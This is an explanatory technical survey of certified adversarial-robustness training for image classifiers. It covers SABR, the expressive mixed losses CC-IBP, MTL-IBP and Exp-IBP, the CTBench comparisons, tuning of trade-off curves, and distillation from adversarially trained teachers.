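*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) introduced SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), which computes interval bounds over a small box inside the epsilon-ball instead of over the whole ball. An attack first finds a point $x_{\text{adv}}$ with a high loss. SABR then takes a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around that point, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and shifts the box inwards if part of it would fall outside the ball. The training loss is the bound loss for this box.

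Shrinking the box reduces the slack. Mao, Müller and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks at $\epsilon = 2/255$ and measured a tightness of 0.803 with interval training and 0.182 with SABR. SABR also had higher ordinary accuracy (75.6% versus 63.0%) and certified accuracy (57.7% versus 51.3%).

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that simple weighted averages work about as well. Let $m(x_{\text{adv}})$ be the vector of margins at the attacked point, $U$ the vector of interval margin bounds over the whole ball, and $\alpha$ a weight between 0 and 1. CC-IBP averages the margins and then applies the loss, while MTL-IBP applies the loss first and averages the results:

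$$\text{CC-IBP} = L\big((1-\alpha)\, m(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, U,\; y\big),$$

$$\text{MTL-IBP} = (1-\alpha)\, L\big(m(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + \alpha\, L(U, y).$$

CC stands for "convex combination" and MTL for "multi-task learning". Cross-entropy is convex in the margins, so CC-IBP is never larger than MTL-IBP for the same $\alpha$. A third variant, Exp-IBP, multiplies $L(m(x_{\text{adv}}), y)^{1-\alpha}$ by $L(U, y)^{\alpha}$, which averages the logarithms of the two losses. It is also never larger than MTL-IBP.

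De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses $L_\alpha$ expressive if it meets three conditions:

- $L_\alpha$ always lies between the attack loss and the bound loss.
- $L_\alpha$ is continuous in $\alpha$ and increases with it.
- $L_0$ is the attack loss and $L_1$ is the bound loss.

All three averages are expressive, and so is SABR with $\lambda$ in the role of $\alpha$. They hypothesize that such losses succeed because of this range of adjustment, and that the formula itself matters little. When they tuned SABR as carefully as their own losses on Tiny-ImageNet and on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, all four performed similarly.

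### One mixture worked by hand

Take the example network with $\epsilon = 1$ and a weight of 0.1 on the bound. Suppose the attack has reached $(1, 0)$, where the margin is −0.5. The interval bound is 1.5. CC-IBP mixes the margins first:

$$0.9 \times (-0.5) + 0.1 \times 1.5 = -0.3, \qquad \ln\big(1 + e^{-0.3}\big) = 0.554.$$

MTL-IBP mixes the two cross-entropies:

$$0.9 \times 0.474 + 0.1 \times 1.701 = 0.597.$$

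For SABR with $\lambda = 0.1$, the small box is centred at $(0.9, 0)$ with radius 0.1. Each hidden unit then has an upper limit of 1.1, so the margin bound is $2.2 - 2.5 = -0.3$, the same as the mixed margin in CC-IBP.

All three losses are above the true worst-case loss of 0.474, because the attack found the worst point and an expressive loss is never below the attack loss. If the attack starts in the left triangle at $(-0.5, 0)$, it stays there with a margin of −2.5, and the order changes.

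| Loss | Attack reaches −0.5 | Attack stays at −2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| attack loss | 0.474 | 0.079 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.539 | 0.107 |
| SABR | 0.554 | 0.079 |
| CC-IBP | 0.554 | 0.116 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.597 | 0.241 |
| bound loss | 1.701 | 1.701 |

In the last column, every mixture is below the true worst-case loss of 0.474, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low worst-case loss at this point. Unlike the attack loss, the averages still give a gradient to the weights into and out of the hidden units, because $U$ covers the whole ball. SABR gives those weights no gradient because both units are off throughout its small box.

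An earlier variant of the network shows why a small weight $\alpha$ on the bound preserves accuracy. In that variant, a weight $a$ multiplied $x_2$, and the interval margin bound was $2a - 0.5$, although the true worst-case margin was −0.5 for every $a$. At $a = 1$, the bound loss has a slope of 1.64 with respect to $a$, so training pushes the network to ignore $x_2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the attack at $(1, 0)$, the slope falls to 0.16 for MTL-IBP and 0.09 for CC-IBP. The network can then keep using $x_2$ if that helps it classify other inputs.

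### Choosing the weight

The best weight depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best compromise between ordinary and certified accuracy at a weight of about 0.5 for $\epsilon = 8/255$. For $\epsilon = 2/255$, it was about 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP may need less weight because, in the example network, its loss is about twice as sensitive to the interval bound at equal weights. Increasing the weight always lowers ordinary accuracy, but certified accuracy can rise at first, because the verifier can't finish when the weight is too small, and then fall as the network becomes less accurate.

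The mixture whose training loss is closest to the estimated worst-case loss often does not produce the best network. De Palma and colleagues found this by training CIFAR-10 networks with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR at several mixing weights. They estimated the worst-case loss on 100 validation images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per margin, and counted as best the network with the lowest sum of ordinary loss and estimated worst-case loss. The best networks had training losses above the estimate at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and below it at 8/255. Because the estimate is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, the training losses at 2/255 also exceeded the true loss, but those at 8/255 could have been above or below it.

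### CTBench: the same conditions for every method

Published comparisons often mix results obtained with different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main methods in one code library, with the same seven-layer convolutional network and complete verifier, and tuned each method's settings systematically. They also corrected the handling of batch normalisation. Earlier code could use different normalisation statistics for the clean loss and the attack loss within one training step, so the two losses effectively came from slightly different networks.

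The table gives three figures per network. Attack-tested accuracy is the share of test images on which the attacks fail. The share on which the network is truly robust lies between the certified accuracy and the attack-tested accuracy.

| Setting | Training | Ordinary | Attack-tested | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD only | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
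| | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD only | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0 |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD only | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |
| | SABR | 30.58% | 21.16% | 20.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

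At the two smaller radii, MTL-IBP beats IBP by about eight percentage points in certified accuracy and by more in ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, their certified accuracies are practically equal and only ordinary accuracy improves. The true robust accuracy of the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 is between 64.41% and 67.69%. For the PGD-trained network, it is between roughly zero and 72.41%, so we can't determine from the table which of the two is more robust.

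The zeros in the table are based on little evidence. Mao and colleagues tried to verify only ten images per adversarially trained network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and certified none. De Palma later ran a verifier on 500 images for similar networks and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. At 17.4%, a sample of ten images would contain no certified image about 15% of the time.

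With careful tuning, later methods improved on IBP less than published results had suggested. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, IBP left 8% more images uncertified than the best later method in the published results, but only 2.5% more under equal conditions. The methods also fail on largely the same images. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images at this radius, 9,180 were certified for all six networks, each trained by a different certified method, and 452 were certified for none. If the networks had erred independently, about 6,816 images would have been certified for all six, and every image would have been certified for at least one. Mao and colleagues conclude that some images may be intrinsically hard to certify.

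CTBench also measured tightness and found that networks with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy at the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It found no clear relation at the large radii. Training less strongly for tight interval bounds therefore helps reliably only at small radii.

### Trade-off curves instead of single results

Comparing methods by a single pair of accuracies can still mislead, because every method can trade some certified accuracy for ordinary accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues compared entire trade-off curves (Pareto fronts). A network lies on the curve if no other network found for that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

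For each method and dataset, three automated searches of 100 training runs each varied the learning rate, the schedule, the training radius, the attack and the mixing weights together. Complete verification of 300 networks would have taken too long, so the searches used faster verifiers. Only networks on or near the resulting curve went through branch and bound, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

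The next table gives two points from each curve as certified accuracy, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. Kaulen and colleagues picked these points to compare with earlier publications, so they are not the ends of the curves.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99% (69.18%) | 35.35% (50.98%) | 21.60% (32.12%) |
| | 55.54% (71.40%) | 35.09% (52.59%) | 20.79% (34.24%) |
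| CROWN-IBP | 60.94% (76.33%) | 34.41% (52.47%) | 22.20% (30.82%) |
| | 59.86% (76.78%) | 33.77% (55.11%) | 20.71% (32.38%) |
| SABR | 64.44% (80.15%) | 34.96% (54.93%) | 28.86% (40.61%) |
| | 64.11% (81.96%) | 34.26% (56.06%) | 27.42% (42.10%) |
| MTL-IBP | 64.54% (79.87%) | 35.27% (54.18%) | 30.67% (39.75%) |
| | 63.99% (79.95%) | 34.49% (55.29%) | 30.45% (39.80%) |

SABR and MTL-IBP perform best at the two smaller radii. SABR leads when ordinary accuracy has priority, and MTL-IBP leads when certified accuracy does, though only by a small margin on CIFAR-10. The older methods still gained a great deal from tuning. At 2/255, tuning raised CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy by about five points and its certified accuracy by six or seven over its original result. Its best settings at this radius kept much of the linear relaxation until the end of training, while those at 8/255 phased it out almost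 completely. Moving gradually from the clean loss to the bound loss was important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

At 8/255, all four methods contribute points to the combined curve. The tabulated points don't support Kaulen and colleagues' claim that IBP and CROWN-IBP are strongest there when ordinary accuracy has priority. SABR has the highest ordinary accuracy, and both of its points beat at least one CROWN-IBP point on both measures. The differences are small. IBP reached a certified accuracy of 34.97% in 2021, and no certified accuracy in the column is more than half a point higher. Ordinary accuracy has risen more, from 48.94% to around 55%.

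In the comparison by De Palma and colleagues, the best certified accuracy at 8/255 is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, a different kind of network with a built-in Lipschitz constant for the maximum norm. Its ordinary accuracy is 54.84%. At 2/255 its certified accuracy is only 56.94%, well below that of the mixed losses. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at the larger radius.

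Most of these figures overestimate performance on new images. Researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for the table above to keep it comparable. They repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a validation set taken from the training images. The test-tuned curve was better throughout for every method at 2/255, and almost throughout at 8/255. Part of the difference may come from training on fewer images, but choosing the best of 300 runs on the test set also favours lucky runs. Retraining with three random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, as large as many of the differences between methods.

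### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks have much better ordinary accuracy than certifiably trained ones, so researchers have tried to transfer some of it. In distillation, a network called the student learns to imitate a second network, the teacher. De Palma uses a PGD-trained teacher with the same architecture as the student and adds a version of the feature penalty described earlier to CC-IBP:

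$$\text{CC-Dist} = \text{CC-IBP} + \beta \sum_i \max\big( (\underline{h}_i - t_i)^2,\; (\overline{h}_i - t_i)^2 \big).$$

Here $t_i$ is the teacher's value for feature $i$ at the unperturbed input, and the features are the values that enter the last layer. The limits $\underline{h}_i$ and $\overline{h}_i$ mix the student's feature at the attacked point with its interval limits, using the same weight $\alpha$ as the main loss. Suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's value at the attacked point is 1.2, and the student's interval runs from 0 to 2. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the mixed limits are 1.08 and 1.28, so the penalty is 0.078, compared with 1 for the full interval.

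The table gives averages over six runs, first for CC-IBP alone and then for CC-IBP with the teacher. The attack-tested figures come from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary | Attack-tested | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% → 81.59% | 69.03% → 70.62% | 63.51% → 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% → 55.18% | 36.06% → 36.40% | 34.89% → 35.05% |
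| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% → 43.86% | 30.00% → 32.30% | 26.45% → 27.61% |
| ImageNet (64 × 64), 1/255 | 26.41% → 28.62% | 16.75% → 18.35% | 13.56% → 14.12% |

Only the two robustness gains at 8/255 are within the statistical uncertainty. Teachers trained without attacks gave worse results, so the student seems to benefit from the teacher's robust features and not just from its accuracy. The students are much less accurate than their teachers on ordinary images. In one run on CIFAR-10, the student scored 81.55% at 2/255 and 55.13% at 8/255, compared with 88.23% and 78.16% for the teachers. On the reduced ImageNet, the student scored 28.17% and the teacher 40.30%.

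Melis and colleagues distil the teacher's output probabilities instead. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

$$(1 - \alpha)\, \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, L(U, y),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term replaces the attack loss. Ordinary cross-entropy at the attacked point keeps falling as the margin goes to minus infinity, but the divergence is lowest at a finite margin. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 in a two-class problem, the target margin is $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.20$.

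This term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the teacher gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5 and the student gives the correct one 0.99 at the worst point, the divergence is 1.61 while the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.01. AD-CERT is therefore not expressive in the strict sense. It still reached certified accuracies of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on Tiny-ImageNet, with ordinary accuracies of 79.21%, 53.69% and 40.06%. So a loss can do well without meeting the strict definition if it balances an attack term against a bound term.

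Melis and colleagues call these the best certified results for ReLU networks, based on a comparison with CTBench's figures. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the later curves show that MTL-IBP reached 30.67% without a teacher, at almost the same ordinary accuracy. At 2/255, AD-CERT is still about half a point ahead of the best tabulated result, a gap roughly equal to the variation between seeds.

It is also unclear which of the two kinds of distillation is better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 65.20% for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-Dist, using the same teachers and training code for both. However, they ran CC-Dist with settings chosen for AD-CERT, and in De Palma's own experiments CC-Dist averaged 64.43% certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. CC-Dist had the higher ordinary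 accuracy in all three of their comparisons.

### Using the bound loss against attacks alone

A certified-training loss can also help people who don't need certificates and only want a network that withstands known attacks. De Palma, Durand and colleagues found that networks trained on stronger attacks had lower interval bound losses, even though they weren't trained on interval bounds. On CIFAR-10, this loss fell as the number of PGD steps increased. The researchers then asked whether deliberately lowering it would help networks trained on single-step attacks, which take little compute.

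Networks trained on single-step attacks are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which their robustness to PGD attacks collapses. Exp-IBP prevented this in common test settings when tuned to do so. In some of these settings, it matched or beat training on five-step PGD while using only single-step attacks. On CIFAR-10 at large perturbation radii, even pure interval training made shallower, longer-trained networks withstand attacks better than ten-step PGD training did.

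These gains do not extend to every adversarial method. In the CTBench results at 8/255, SABR's attack-tested accuracy of 36.11% is slightly above the 35.93% for PGD training. But EDAC, a more recent adversarial training method, reaches 42.48%, and its ordinary accuracy is 78.95%, compared with 52.71% for SABR. Interval bounds also add computation to each training step, so De Palma, Durand and colleagues propose ForwAbs, a penalty that requires less computation. It imitates the effect of the interval loss with one extra network evaluation, and it also prevented catastrophic overfitting.
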